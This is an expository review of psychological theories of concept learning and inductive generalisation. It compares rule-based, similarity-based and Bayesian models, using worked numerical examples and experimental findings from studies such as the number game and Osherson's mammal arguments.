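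Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley (1994), in *Rule-Plus-Exception Model of Classification Learning*, proposed that when no simple rule works, as in the harder divisions, people use an imperfect rule and memorise the cases it gets wrong. In this model, a hypothesis is a rule about one attribute, or a combination if necessary, plus any remembered exceptions. Learners pick an attribute partly at random and keep the rule if it sorts enough cases correctly over a trial period. Otherwise they try another.

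The model is easiest to follow on a set of nine items that researchers have used in at least 30 studies, according to Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho in *Categorization and Concepts*. The items have sometimes been drawings of rocket ships. Suppose five ships belong to category A and four to category B. Four A ships have wide wings, and three B ships have narrow ones, so the rule "wide wings means A" sorts seven of the nine correctly and leaves two exceptions to memorise. Likewise, four A ships have a forked tail and three B ships have a plain one, so "forked tail means A" does equally well, with two different exceptions.

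Two learners can thus reach a perfect score with different rules and still disagree about some new ships. If a ship has wide wings and a plain tail, the first learner will put it in A and the second will put it in B. If half of a group uses each rule, the group will look undecided about this ship, although no individual is. As with the smooth learning curves, a gradual pattern in the average can come from people who each follow a sharp rule.

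Researchers can tell whether people induce rules this way only by looking at individual answers. Palmeri and Nosofsky (1993), in *Generalizations by Rule Models and Exemplar Models of Category Learning*, compared the rule-plus-exception model with a model in which people store the examples they have seen and judge new items by their similarity to them. Both models predicted the average answers very well. The rule model better predicted how many people would sort new items by a rule, while the similarity model better predicted how many would sort them by similarity. Neither model described everyone, because some participants used a rule and others used similarity.

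Models that use stored examples can also explain some results that seem to require rules. Nosofsky and Johansen report that such a model reproduces the order of difficulty that Shepard and his colleagues found, provided that learners pay more attention to the relevant attributes. In *Evaluating categorization and connectionistic models of conceptual rule learning*, Choi told people which attributes were relevant and asked them to look for a rule. A network that learns from stored examples still fitted their learning better than the rule-plus-exception model did. The order of difficulty is therefore weaker evidence for rules than it first appears, because it counts only against similarity models that weigh all attributes equally.

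### Rules as formulas and programs

The rule-plus-exception model treats exceptions as separate from the rule. One can also look for a longer rule that covers every case. For the nine ships, one such rule is that a ship belongs to A if it has at least two of wide wings, a forked tail and, say, a round porthole. Stating this rule using only "and" and "or" takes six conditions: wide wings and a forked tail, or wide wings and a round porthole, or a forked tail and a round porthole.

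Noah Goodman and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-Based Concept Learning*, set out a model that chooses between short, imperfect rules and long, exact ones. A hypothesis is a formula in a small logical language of this kind. A grammar generates the formulas by adding one piece at a time, and since every added piece has a probability below one, longer formulas start out less probable. The score of a formula is this starting probability multiplied by a number for how well it fits the examples, which falls with each example that the formula gets wrong:

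score = starting probability × e^(−b × number of errors)

Here b sets how heavily each error counts. Suppose that every extra condition divides a rule's score by 4 and every error divides it by 3. The exact rule has five more conditions than "wide wings", so its score is divided by 4⁵, or 1,024. "Wide wings" gets two of the nine ships wrong, so its score is divided by 9 each time the learner sees all nine. After three rounds it has been divided by 729, and "wide wings" still scores higher. After the fourth it has been divided by 6,561, and the exact rule scores higher. Learners should therefore begin with a simple rule that has exceptions and move to a more complex one only after much practice.

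The model fits people's judgements about the nine items and about new ones by averaging over many formulas, weighted by their scores. Each formula is a hypothesis that states a definite rule, but a learner who followed the model exactly would never commit to any of them.

Formulas like these can describe categories but not procedures, such as putting a list in order. In *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*, Joshua Rule and colleagues (2024) therefore treat a hypothesis as a small computer program. Their participants saw how a hidden rule changed lists of numbers and had to predict what it would do to the next list. Someone who sees [5, 2, 9] become [2, 9] and [7, 4, 1] become [4, 1] will probably guess that the rule removes the first number.

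There are far too many programs to try one by one, so Rule and colleagues' model searches for ways of revising a program. A learner could start with a program that only records that 5, 2, 9 becomes 2, 9, and then replace those numbers with blanks that any numbers can fill. That one step yields a general rule that a blind search through programs might take very long to reach. The model favors hypotheses that fit the examples and that it can reach in a few such revisions. On 100 rules, it matched people's learning more closely than the alternatives did, while considering far fewer candidates. To do as well as the median person, it needed no more search than people could plausibly manage in the time they had.

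In the card experiments, learners chose from a short list of possible rules, and it was unclear where hypotheses would come from without one. For lists of numbers, the model gives a workable answer to this old worry about the hypothesis-testing view. It relies on the assumption that learners already have suitable operations for building and revising programs, and people may not have an equally suitable set for every subject they learn about.

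### Birds have no simple rule

Many psychologists think that the hypothesis-testing approach suits artificial categories better than real ones. According to Goldstone and colleagues, most researchers who study concept learning do not believe that rules or sharp boundaries define most everyday concepts. In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch asked people to list the features of ordinary things such as chairs and trout. Members of the same category tended to share many features, but she argued that they need not all share a defining feature. Birds, for example, tend to fly, lay eggs and have beaks, but penguins do not fly, and turtles also lay eggs and have beaks.

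The way people generalise from one kind of bird to all birds also doesn't seem to follow a rule. People think a new property of robins is much more likely to belong to all birds than a new property of penguins is, even though any rule that defines birds applies equally to both.

Defenders of rules can answer that people may know a clear rule and still regard some cases as better examples than others. Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman showed this in *What some concepts might not be* (1983). Their participants rated 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, although everyone knows what makes a number odd. People also sometimes ignore appearances and use something more like a rule. Goldstone and colleagues describe experiments in which people read about an animal that looked just like a raccoon but had a skunk's internal organs, parents and offspring, and often called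 it a skunk.

Graded answers can also come from averaging over people who use different rules, as with the rocket ships. But averaging cannot explain the preference for robins over penguins, since nearly all the students whom Osherson and colleagues tested shared it. Rules can explain this grading within each person's judgement only if people spread their confidence over several rules instead of acting on one until it fails. On hearing that penguins have some property, a person might think that it belongs to all birds, only to swimming birds, or only to birds of cold places. Robins bring fewer such narrow alternatives to mind, so the person is more confident that the property belongs to all birds.

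## The view that people generalise by similarity

Similarity could explain why people generalise more readily from robins than from penguins, without assuming that they use a rule or compare hypotheses. Robins resemble most other birds and penguins resemble few, so a new property of robins seems more likely to be shared by the rest. Rips predicted people's estimates from similarity and typicality, but his equation handled only one premise at a time and did not explain why typicality should matter. Two later models extend the idea to several premises and are meant to derive the effect of typicality from similarity. They differ in whether they assume that people also use their knowledge of which categories include others.

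### The similarity-coverage model

Osherson and colleagues proposed that people judge an argument by two quantities. One is how similar the premise categories are to the conclusion category. The other is coverage, which is how similar the premise categories are, on average, to the members of the smallest category that includes premises and conclusion. For an argument from hippos to hamsters, that smallest category is mammals. The model takes a weighted sum of the two:

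strength = a × similarity to the conclusion + (1 − a) × coverage

The weight a lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from person to person. When an argument has several premises, similarity to the conclusion is the greatest similarity between the conclusion category and any premise category. Coverage is the average, across all members of the inclusive category, of each member's greatest similarity to any premise category.

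An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that there are only five kinds of mammal, with these similarities on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Hippo | Rhino | Hamster | Mouse | Lion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippo | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Rhino | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Hamster | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Mouse | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

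When the premise animals are hippos and rhinos, the five animals' greatest similarities to either one are 1, 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, which average to a coverage of 0.58. With hippos and hamsters, the similarities are 1, 0.9, 1, 0.9 and 0.5, and coverage is 0.86. Rhinos add almost no coverage because they resemble the same animals that hippos do, whereas hamsters resemble mice, which hippos do not. This is how the model explains the diversity effect.

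The next table gives the strength of several arguments when a is 0.5. For a conclusion about all mammals, the model measures both similarity to the conclusion and coverage by averaging over the members of the category, so the two are equal as long as every premise is about a mammal. The last row adds trout, which are not mammals, and the coverage of 0.40 in that row is also invented.

| Argument | Similarity to conclusion | Coverage | Strength |
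|---|---|---|---|
| hippos → rhinos | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| hippos → hamsters | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| hippos → all mammals | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| lions → all mammals | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| hippos, rhinos → all mammals | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| hippos, hamsters → all mammals | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| hippos, hamsters, trout → all mammals | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

Lions make a better premise than hippos because they are moderately similar to everything else, which is what typicality means in this model. Typicality also produces a small asymmetry. With these numbers, the argument from lions to hamsters has a strength of 0.55 and the reverse has a strength of 0.53.

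Adding another mammal can never weaken an argument about all mammals, since it can only raise some of the greatest similarities. But adding trout changes the smallest category that includes every species in the argument from mammals to animals, which also contains birds, fish and insects. Three species cover that larger category poorly, so strength falls from 0.86 to 0.63. The same thing happens when orangutans are added to flies in an argument about bees. Orangutans are no more like bees than flies are, so the similarity term stays the same while coverage drops.

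The inclusion fallacy appears in the second and third rows, where hippos support a conclusion about all mammals (0.56) better than one about hamsters (0.38). A conclusion about all mammals cannot be more probable than the same conclusion about hamsters, but the average similarity to mammals can easily exceed the similarity to one unusual mammal. People who substitute an average for "all" will therefore make this mistake.

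Osherson and colleagues also tested the model numerically. They collected ratings of how similar various mammals were and used them to predict how strong people would find many arguments about horses and about all mammals. The predictions followed people's judgements closely. This is better evidence than the list of regularities alone, because the similarity ratings came from a separate task, which left little room to adjust the model afterwards.

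The model depends on people thinking of a suitable inclusive category, and Heit points out that different people might think of different ones. He also notes that the model treats skin colour and obesity alike, although people generalise them very differently within one tribe. Coverage depends only on the categories, and the tribe is the same in both arguments.

Some of Steven Sloman's results are a more direct problem for the model. His participants found "crocodiles, therefore alligators" stronger than "crocodiles and kingsnakes, therefore alligators". The model predicts the opposite. All three animals are reptiles, so adding kingsnakes does not enlarge the category that includes them all and can only improve its coverage, which should make the argument stronger.

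### The feature-based model

In 1993 Sloman published a model that does not use the inclusive category. Sloman and Wisniewski (1992) describe an earlier version in *Extending the Domain of a Feature-based Model of Property Induction*. The model represents each category as a list of features, such as having fur or eating meat, and an argument is strong to the extent that the premise categories share the features of the conclusion category. *A Relevance Theory of Induction* treats the absence of category levels as the model's distinctive property. "Bird" is a list of features just as "robin" is, and nothing marks it as the higher-level category.

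The model is a small network that connects each feature to the new property. All the connections start with a weight of 0. Each premise then raises the weights of its category's features:

new weight = old weight + (1 − old weight) × (1 − activation) × feature value

Activation is how strongly the network already expects the premise category to have the property. An unexpected premise therefore changes the weights more than an expected one. After the last premise, the network calculates the strength of the argument from the features of the conclusion category:

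strength = sum of (weight × feature value) ÷ sum of (feature value)²

When there is one premise and each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), this is the proportion of the conclusion category's features that the premise category shares.

Suppose, again with invented features, that lions have warm blood, fur, claws and a diet of meat, while rabbits have warm blood, fur, burrows and a diet of plants. Learning that lions have a property supports the conclusion that rabbits have it too, with a strength of 2/4, or 0.5. Tigers have warm blood, fur, stripes and a diet of meat. If they are added as a second premise, the network has already connected three of their four features to the property, so activation is 0.75 and the only new feature, stripes, gets a weight of 0.25. Rabbits have no stripes, so the strength stays at 0.5.

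Suppose the second premise is instead about giraffes, which have warm blood, fur, a long neck and a diet of plants. Activation is only 0.5, so eating plants gets a weight of 0.5. Because rabbits eat plants, the argument's strength rises to 2.5/4, or 0.625. The model thus produces the diversity effect without calculating how well lions and giraffes cover the mammals. It also implies that the effect is limited, because a very different premise adds little if it shares few features with the conclusion category.

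Because of the division in the formula, an argument and its reverse can differ in strength. People list more, or stronger, features for tigers than for buffaloes, so the features the two animals share make up a larger part of what people know about buffaloes. The argument from tigers to buffaloes should therefore be stronger than its reverse, and Sloman and Wisniewski report that people often judge it to be stronger. The difference comes from how much people know about each animal, rather than from typicality as in the similarity-coverage model. This fits the evidence that familiarity accounts for some of the apparent effect of typicality.

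To predict people's judgements numerically, Sloman used ratings of mammals' features and adjusted a single number, the cutoff below which he counted a feature as absent. The predictions correlated with the judgements at 0.96, 0.97, 0.59, 0.83 and 0.77 in five sets of data. The first two fits are excellent, but a correlation of 0.59 leaves about two-thirds of the variation in the judgements unexplained.

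Sloman and Wisniewski then tested familiar properties that people cannot easily explain, such as collies hating salted peanuts or wolves having dark tongues. They asked 48 students to judge how likely various conclusions were before and after reading a premise, and to rate how similar the two animals were. Similarity correlated with the students' later estimates at 0.43, even after controlling for their initial estimates. Reversing the arguments also produced the kind of asymmetry the model predicts. So similarity can guide people when a property means something to them but suggests no reason why an animal should have it.

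According to Sloman and Wisniewski, the model accounts for 11 of 12 known regularities. The exception is nonmonotonicity, because a further premise can raise weights but never lower them. They suggest letting old weights decay a little whenever the network learns a new premise. If the network learned that flies have a property and then that aardvarks do too, the features of flies would lose some of their weight, and the argument about bees would become weaker. Decay could explain the result with crocodiles and kingsnakes in the same way. It should also make the order of the premises matter, which offers a way to test the proposal. Kingsnakes could weaken the argument less if they came before crocodiles.

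### Where the two models part

The similarity-coverage and feature-based models predict many of the same judgements, so arguments on which they differ are especially useful for comparing them. They differ on "all animals have the property, therefore all mammals have it" and "all animals have the property, therefore all reptiles have it". Both arguments are deductively valid. Someone who uses a hierarchy of categories should find both perfectly strong, and the similarity-coverage model predicts that people will. But people find the argument about mammals stronger. The feature-based model easily explains this, because people's idea of an animal has more in common with a mammal than with a reptile.

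People also make such judgements about things other than animals. *Categorical Inference Is Not a Tree* (Sloman, 1998) reports five experiments with natural kinds, manufactured things and kinds of people. One argument was that all electronic equipment has parts made of germanium, and therefore all stereos do. Participants often rated such conclusions as less than certain even though they agreed that stereos are electronic equipment. They did so even when the wording made clear that the statements applied to "all" members of the category. They tended to give higher ratings when the two categories were more similar.

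These results are evidence against the idea that people automatically pass properties down a mental tree of categories. But reminding people that all sparrows are animals prevents the error, so a model without a hierarchy needs an addition to describe how thinking of that relation changes their judgments.

The evidence on typicality is less favourable to Sloman's model. Heit considers two premise categories that share equally many features with the conclusion category, but one is more typical than the other. Rips's results suggest that the more typical one should make the stronger argument. The similarity-coverage model predicts this because a typical premise has better coverage, but the feature-based model predicts no difference. Heit adds that Sloman's model seems to predict an effect of how typical the conclusion is, which fits the slight preference for typical conclusions reported in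 Hampton and Cannon's *Category-based induction: An effect of conclusion typicality* (2004). Neither model therefore accounts for both effects. A combined model might do better if it assumed that people usually judge by feature overlap and also consider coverage when they have a particular inclusive category in mind.

The asymmetry can also come from similarity itself. In Amos Tversky's 1977 model, similarity increases with the features two things share and decreases with the features only one of them has, and the features unique to each thing can carry different weights. Tversky found that people rate North Korea as more similar to China than China is to North Korea. In *Features of Similarity and Category-Based Induction*, Heit applies this model to typicality, asymmetry and diversity in induction. Such a theory has less need for a separate coverage term, but its predictions depend on which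 features enter the comparison.

### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought this dependence was fatal to similarity as an explanation. In 1972 he called similarity "a pretender, an imposter, a quack". Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) explain in *Respects for Similarity* that any two things share countless properties and differ in countless others. Hippos and hamsters, for example, both weigh less than a cathedral and both lack gills. "John is similar to Bill" conveys little until the speaker adds that both are keen chess players, and then the claim of similarity adds nothing. If so, the real explanation of an inference is why certain properties counted and others did not, and a psychologist who cites only similarity has left it out.

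Psychologists can answer that people agree fairly well when they rate similarity, and that the ratings predict other judgements. A critic could reply that researchers and participants take for granted that the same properties matter, and that the agreement would disappear if the setting changed. Medin and colleagues describe several changes of this kind. People who rated a snake and a raccoon found them much more similar when the experimenter mentioned pets. In one of Tversky's experiments, people chose the country most similar to Austria from a list of three. When the list was Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% Hungary. Poland and Hungary were communist at the time, so the first list drew attention to politics and the second to geography.

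This is awkward for both models of induction because they start from similarities between pairs of animals, or from features of single animals, and keep these fixed whatever else the argument mentions. If mentioning Norway can change how similar Sweden seems to Austria, mentioning a third animal might change how similar a premise category seems to the conclusion. Mentioning kingsnakes may change how similar crocodiles and alligators seem, although the order of events in people's minds is hard to establish from their ratings.

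Medin and colleagues accept that similarity varies but deny that it is arbitrary. They argue that comparing two things helps to determine which respects count. Someone comparing England with the United States, for example, might think of English football, look for it in the United States, and remember that Americans play it too. People also match up systems of related properties and don't just count separate ones. Medin and colleagues expect someone who hears that an unfamiliar animal called a quagga is similar to a zebra to be fairly confident that it has hooves but less sure about stripes, because hooves are related to many other properties of zebras. They offer this as an intuition and not as a finding.

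They also point out that similarity in a single stated respect would be of little use for induction. Knowing that two animals are both brown gives no reason to think they share an enzyme, but knowing that they are alike in many ways, including some that nobody has listed, does. Goodman's proposal to replace every mention of similarity with a particular shared property would therefore remove what makes similarity a sensible guide to unknown properties.

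This reply works best for ordinary comparisons between familiar things. Medin and colleagues offer no computational model that covers all their results, and they concede that for abstract categories the choice of respects may provide most of the explanation. They also discuss an experiment by Rips in which people imagined an object three inches across. People thought it more similar to a quarter than to a pizza but more likely to be a pizza, presumably because pizzas vary in size and quarters do not. So if similarity means physical resemblance, it does not determine even this simple judgement.

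*From Similarity to Chance* (2007) proposes that similarity can still explain an inference, provided the same properties come to mind when people judge similarity and when they judge the argument. Its example is a well-known puzzle about Linda, whose description makes her sound like a feminist. People think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The properties that make Linda seem similar to a feminist bank teller probably also come to mind when people estimate the probabilities, and independent ratings of similarity predict these estimates accurately.

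Blank properties meet this condition fairly well. "Sesamoid bones" gives people little reason to think about diet or habitat, so they compare the animals in the same general way as when someone asks how alike two birds are. A property that points to a particular respect, such as hunting at night, can change which animals count as similar. Goodman's objection therefore limits the similarity view more than it refutes it. The models would be circular if researchers had chosen the respects after seeing which arguments people preferred, but the researchers collected the similarity and feature ratings separately.

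### Labels and appearances in children's reasoning

The theory that people simply generalise to whatever looks alike should describe young children best, so they provide a different test of it. Even babies generalise in this way to some extent. In 1993 Dare Baldwin and colleagues let infants aged 9 to 14 months discover that a can-shaped toy wailed when squeezed. The infants then expected a similar-looking toy to do the same.

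In *Categories and Induction in Young Children* (1986), Susan Gelman and Ellen Markman tested whether children generalise by appearance or by category membership. They showed 4-year-olds sets of pictures in which the two conflicted. For example, a blackbird looks more like a bat than like a flamingo, but the blackbird and the flamingo are both birds. They named the animals and asked about unfamiliar properties, such as how an animal feeds its young. The children followed the category about two-thirds of the time. Gelman and Markman concluded that children this young already assume that members of a category share properties they can't see.

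In *The Development of Induction within Natural Kind and Artifact Categories*, Gelman (1988) asked how far such inferences reach. She told preschool and school-age children a fact about one object, such as that an apple has pectin inside, and asked whether it also held for other apples, a banana and a stereo. In another item, described by Heit, children extended a property of one daffodil most readily to another daffodil, then less and less to a rose, a houseplant and a bowl. This gradient could come from similarity or from a belief that narrow categories are more uniform than broad ones, and Gelman's results alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

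Vladimir Sloutsky and Anna Fisher (2004), in *Induction and Categorization in Young Children*, offered another explanation of the experiments with birds and bats. The children had seen the animals and heard the experimenter call two of them "bird". Sloutsky and Fisher proposed that young children treat a shared word as another similarity between two things, like a shared colour or shape. Children may give the word a lot of weight without understanding that it names a kind of animal with a common inner nature.

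In their model, each mismatch between two pictures or their labels multiplies their similarity by a number below 1. The child then chooses between two animals in proportion to their similarity to the target. In an invented example, the target blackbird differs from the bat in one visible feature and from the flamingo in three. Each visible mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.7, and a different label multiplies it by 0.3. Without labels, the bat has a similarity of 0.7 and the flamingo 0.7³, or 0.343, so the child should choose the flamingo about 33% of the time. With labels, the bat's similarity drops to 0.21 and the flamingo's stays at 0.343, so the child should choose the flamingo about 62% of the time. This is close to what Gelman and Markman found, and the model doesn't assume that the child has any idea of what makes something a bird.

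Sloutsky and Fisher also used memory to study what children attend to while they reason. In *When Development and Learning Decrease Memory* (2004), they showed five-year-olds and adults pictures of animals, asked which ones shared a hidden property with a certain cat, and then gave them an unexpected memory test. Adults who had made these judgements were poor at telling the cats they had seen from new ones, as if they had noted only that each picture showed a cat. The children remembered the individual cats well, but their memory fell to the adults' level after the experimenters taught them to judge by category.

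This is good evidence that the children examined the pictures in detail, but weaker evidence that they had no category in mind, since a child might look carefully at an animal and still rely on knowing that it is a cat. Adults may also have remembered less because they recognised the cats sooner and stopped looking.

The type of word matters too. In a study by Gelman and John Coley (1990), children as young as two could make inferences from category membership even when appearances pointed the other way, but only when they heard a shared label such as "bird". Hearing a shared description of a passing state, such as "wet", did not help. If labels worked only as shared sounds, "wet" should have helped as well. A defender of the similarity model can give nouns more weight than adjectives, but then has to explain why children treat them differently.

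Part of the explanation may be that a noun changes how children compare things. Medin and colleagues describe an experiment in which 3-year-olds saw an object and had to find another one. If the experimenter had called the object a "wug", the children paid more attention to shape and less to size or texture. The noun did more than add one shared feature to the total, because it showed the children which visible property to compare.

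According to Heit, experiments by Florian in 1994 found that both adults and children as young as three generalised more readily between things that looked alike or shared other attributes, beyond any effect of category membership. Researchers on both sides can accept this, but they dispute whether children also understand category membership as a reason for inference, and at what age. Sloutsky and colleagues (2015) still describe the origins of early induction as the subject of a long-standing debate.

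The dispute matters less for the similarity view in general than it may seem, because the similarity-coverage model already relies on categories and Sloman's formula does not restrict features to visible ones. For example, "has the insides of a bird" can be a feature that blackbirds share with flamingos but not with bats. But every hidden feature makes the theory harder to refute, unless researchers can show separately that the child believes in it.

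## The view that people weigh many hypotheses by probability

On the Bayesian view, someone who hears that penguins have a new property considers several groups that might share it, such as all birds or only swimming birds. They give each group a probability and use all of these probabilities to judge whether another animal has the property. The view is named after Thomas Bayes, whose eighteenth-century theorem specifies how far a probability should change in light of evidence. Psychologists who take this view hope to explain with a single calculation why people sometimes seem to follow a rule and sometimes seem to go by similarity.

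### Priors, likelihoods and sums

In a Bayesian model of induction, a hypothesis is a set of things that might share the property, and the hypothesis space contains every set that the learner could consider. Each hypothesis has a prior, which is its probability before the learner sees any examples. It also has a likelihood, which is the probability of getting these examples if the hypothesis is true. The learner multiplies the two, then divides by the total for all hypotheses so that the results add up to 1:

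P(h | examples) = P(examples | h) × P(h) ÷ total

The result is the hypothesis's posterior, its probability given the examples. To judge a new case, the learner adds up the posteriors of all the hypotheses that include it. Suppose a person who has learned that penguins have a property gives 50% to the hypothesis that all birds have it, 30% to swimming birds and 20% to penguins alone. Ducks then have an 80% chance of sharing the property, and sparrows 50%.

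### The size principle

The likelihood depends on how the examples came about. In strong sampling, someone draws them at random from among the things that have the property. If a hypothesis h covers |h| things, each of them has a 1/|h| chance of turning up on any draw. For n independent examples that all belong to h, the likelihood is therefore

P(examples | h) = (1 / |h|)ⁿ

and it is 0 if any example falls outside h. A smaller hypothesis that fits the examples thus has a higher likelihood than a larger one, and its advantage multiplies with every example. This is the size principle.

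In weak sampling, someone picks things without regard to whether they have the property, then learns whether they do. A person who draws a number at random from 1 to 100 has a 1 in 100 chance of drawing 16 whatever the rule is, and every hypothesis that includes 16 predicts that it will fit, so these hypotheses all have the same likelihood. Learning that 16 fits rules out any hypothesis that excludes it, but does not favour small hypotheses over large ones. Researchers have since varied how examples are chosen to see whether people take the method of selection into account.

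Suppose a hidden rule covers some of the numbers from 1 to 100, and the first example is 16. Two possible rules are "powers of two", which covers six numbers from 2 to 64, and "even numbers", which covers fifty. With equal priors and strong sampling, the odds in favour of powers of two are 1/6 to 1/50, or about 8 to 1. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they are (50/6)⁴ to 1, or about 4,800 to 1. "Even numbers" still fits every example, but four random draws from the even numbers would all be powers of two only about once in 4,800 tries.

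The next table adds two hypotheses, multiples of four (25 numbers) and numbers from 11 to 20 (10 numbers), and again gives every hypothesis an equal prior. It shows the resulting probability that each of four other numbers fits the rule.

| New number | Strong sampling, after 16 | Strong sampling, after 16, 8, 2, 64 | Weak sampling, after 16 | Weak sampling, after 16, 8, 2, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
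| 32 | 69% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 12 | 49% | 0.02% | 75% | 50% |
| 18 | 37% | 0.02% | 50% | 50% |
| 17 | 31% | 0% | 25% | 0% |

With strong sampling, the learner gives graded answers at first and ends up almost certain about each number. Seeing more powers of two never lets the learner distinguish powers of two from even numbers when sampling is weak.

### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum asked eight people to imagine a computer program that accepts some numbers and rejects others. They saw one or four random examples of numbers the program accepted, then rated the probability that it would accept each of 30 other numbers.

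After a single example, people gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with slightly higher ones for numbers that were arithmetically similar to the example or close to it in size. When the example was 16, they rated 8 above 9 and 17 above 87. When it was 60, they rated 50 above 51 and 63 above 43.

The pattern changed with four examples: after 16, 8, 2 and 64, people rated powers of two close to 1 and everything else close to 0. After 60, 80, 10 and 30, they did the same with multiples of ten, although multiples of five and even numbers also fit those examples. The size principle favors multiples of ten over multiples of five by 2⁴, or 16 to 1, and over even numbers by 5⁴, or 625 to 1.

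Four examples sometimes produced a gradual decline in ratings rather than a sharp rule. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, ratings fell gradually on either side, dropping below one half for numbers more than about 2 or 3 beyond the smallest or largest example. The same formula explains this. The range from 16 to 23 contains eight numbers and the range from 15 to 24 contains ten, so four examples favour the narrower range by only (10/8)⁴, or about 2.4 to 1. Many overlapping ranges therefore remain plausible, and numbers further from the examples belong to fewer of them.

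Tenenbaum's full model used 5,083 hypotheses, made up of the 5,050 possible ranges of consecutive numbers and 33 sets with a mathematical property, such as squares, primes, multiples of seven or numbers ending in the same digit. Earlier analyses of how similar people find the digits from 0 to 9 had turned up the same two kinds of set, such as {2, 4, 8} and {1, 2, 3, 4}, so he did not choose them merely to suit his results. He split the prior probability equally between the mathematical sets and the ranges, and made ranges of medium length more probable than very short or very long ones. The model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings.

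### Rule testing and similarity as special cases

Tenenbaum's model combines the size principle with averaging over hypotheses, and removing either one leaves something like an older theory. Without the size principle, the learner counts how many of the sets that contain all the examples also contain the new number. If each set is a feature, such as being even or lying between 10 and 20, this count measures similarity by shared features. This version of the model accounted for 74% of the variation in the ratings. It did well after one example but could not explain why people's answers sharpened after four.

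Without averaging, the learner applies only the smallest hypothesis that fits the examples. This kind of rule learning accounted for 47% of the variation. It worked for the powers of two but failed when no single hypothesis stood out. After the example 16 alone, the learner would accept no other number, because the smallest set that fits is 16 itself.

On this account, rules and similarity are two ends of one scale. People appear to follow a rule when one hypothesis has nearly all the probability, and to judge by similarity when many overlapping hypotheses share it. Tenenbaum allows that the brain might use separate processes for the two, each approximating the full calculation where it works best.

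He reports the same shift in a word-learning task. People saw one or three photographs of objects labelled "blicket", such as a toy animal, and picked out other blickets from 24 objects. After one example, people were more likely to choose an object the more it resembled the example, but after three dalmatians they mostly chose only dalmatians. The Bayesian model accounted for 98% of the variation, compared with 83% without the size principle and 76% without averaging. When the concepts were rectangles in a space of continuous measurements, very many hypotheses had almost the same size, and people needed about 50 examples to settle on the tightest one.

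The number experiment was small, and the model had two adjustable values. The comparison also puts rule testing at a disadvantage by having it start with the narrowest possible rule, which people in the card experiments did not always do. As with the rocket ships, the graded averages after the example 16 could also come from people who each followed a different rule. That explanation works less well for the examples around 20, where all eight people showed much the same gradient.

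### From numbers to animals

Heit applied Bayes's theorem to arguments about animals in 1998. Suppose cows can get a certain disease and the question is whether sheep can too. The learner starts with some belief in each of four possibilities.

| Who can get the disease | Before the premise | After learning that cows can |
|---|---|---|
| Cows and sheep | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Cows only | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Sheep only | 0.05 | 0 |
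| Neither | 0.20 | 0 |

The premise rules out the last two possibilities. The first two keep their ratio of 14 to 1, so the probability for sheep rises from 0.75 to 0.93. This calculation uses weak sampling, since both surviving hypotheses predict the premise equally well.

Heit proposed that people get their priors from properties they already know. The numbers in the table would result if someone recalled 20 properties, with 14 belonging to both animals, one to cows only, one to sheep only and four to neither. Similar animals make strong arguments because they share many known properties. Atypical animals make weaker premises because, as Rips said, they share fewer. Diverse premises strengthen an argument because few familiar properties are shared by, say, cows and hedgehogs but no other animals.

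The proposal also explains why people generalised so freely from one piece of floridium. If they think that either every sample conducts electricity or none does, one sample is enough to show which is true. For obesity among the Barratos, they might consider every proportion from 0% to 100%. If they at first consider all of these equally likely, seeing one obese man should raise the proportion they expect from 50% to only about 67%.

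Heit considered the main weakness of his model to be that nobody had fully tested it. He had shown how it could produce the known regularities but had not used it to predict people's judgements. To do so, a researcher would need a way to find the prior for every possible set of animals, and ten species allow 1,024 sets.

### Testing the account on Osherson's arguments

Sanjana and Tenenbaum took up this problem in *Bayesian Models of Inductive Generalization* (2002), using two sets of judgements about ten mammals that Osherson and colleagues had published. One set covered 36 specific arguments, from two species to horses, and the other covered 45 general arguments, from three species to all mammals.

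They built the hypothesis space from other people's ratings of how similar the ten mammals were. A standard clustering method joined the most similar animals first and then joined the resulting groups, until all ten formed one tree with 19 groups, counting each species as a group. A hypothesis could be any one of these groups or a combination of two or three. Hypotheses that combined more groups had lower priors, and the likelihood followed the size principle.

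These two factors can favour different hypotheses. Suppose the examples are one cow and one seal, and each extra group divides the prior by 50. "Cows and seals alone" needs two groups, while "all ten mammals" needs only one, so its prior is 50 times higher. The two examples favour the smaller set by (10/2)², or 25 to 1, so "all ten mammals" is still twice as probable. After another cow and another seal, the likelihood favours the smaller set by 625 to 1, and "cows and seals alone" becomes about 12 times as probable as "all ten mammals". The trade-off resembles the one between short and long rules in Noah Goodman's model.

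Sanjana and Tenenbaum compared this model with the similarity-coverage model, which uses the greatest similarity to any premise animal, and with a version that adds up the similarities to all the premise animals. They also ran an experiment in which 24 people judged 28 sets of examples. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's judgements.

| Data | Bayesian model | Greatest similarity | Summed similarity |
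|---|---|---|---|
| 45 general arguments | 0.94 | 0.87 | −0.33 |
| 36 specific arguments | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| New experiment, horses as conclusion | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.39 |

Sanjana and Tenenbaum add that Sloman's feature-based model fitted the two older sets worse than greatest similarity did. The Bayesian model's lead over greatest similarity is consistent but modest. They argue that the Bayesian model also has a better rationale, because similarity alone doesn't explain why people should use the greatest similarity rather than the sum, or why they should also need coverage.

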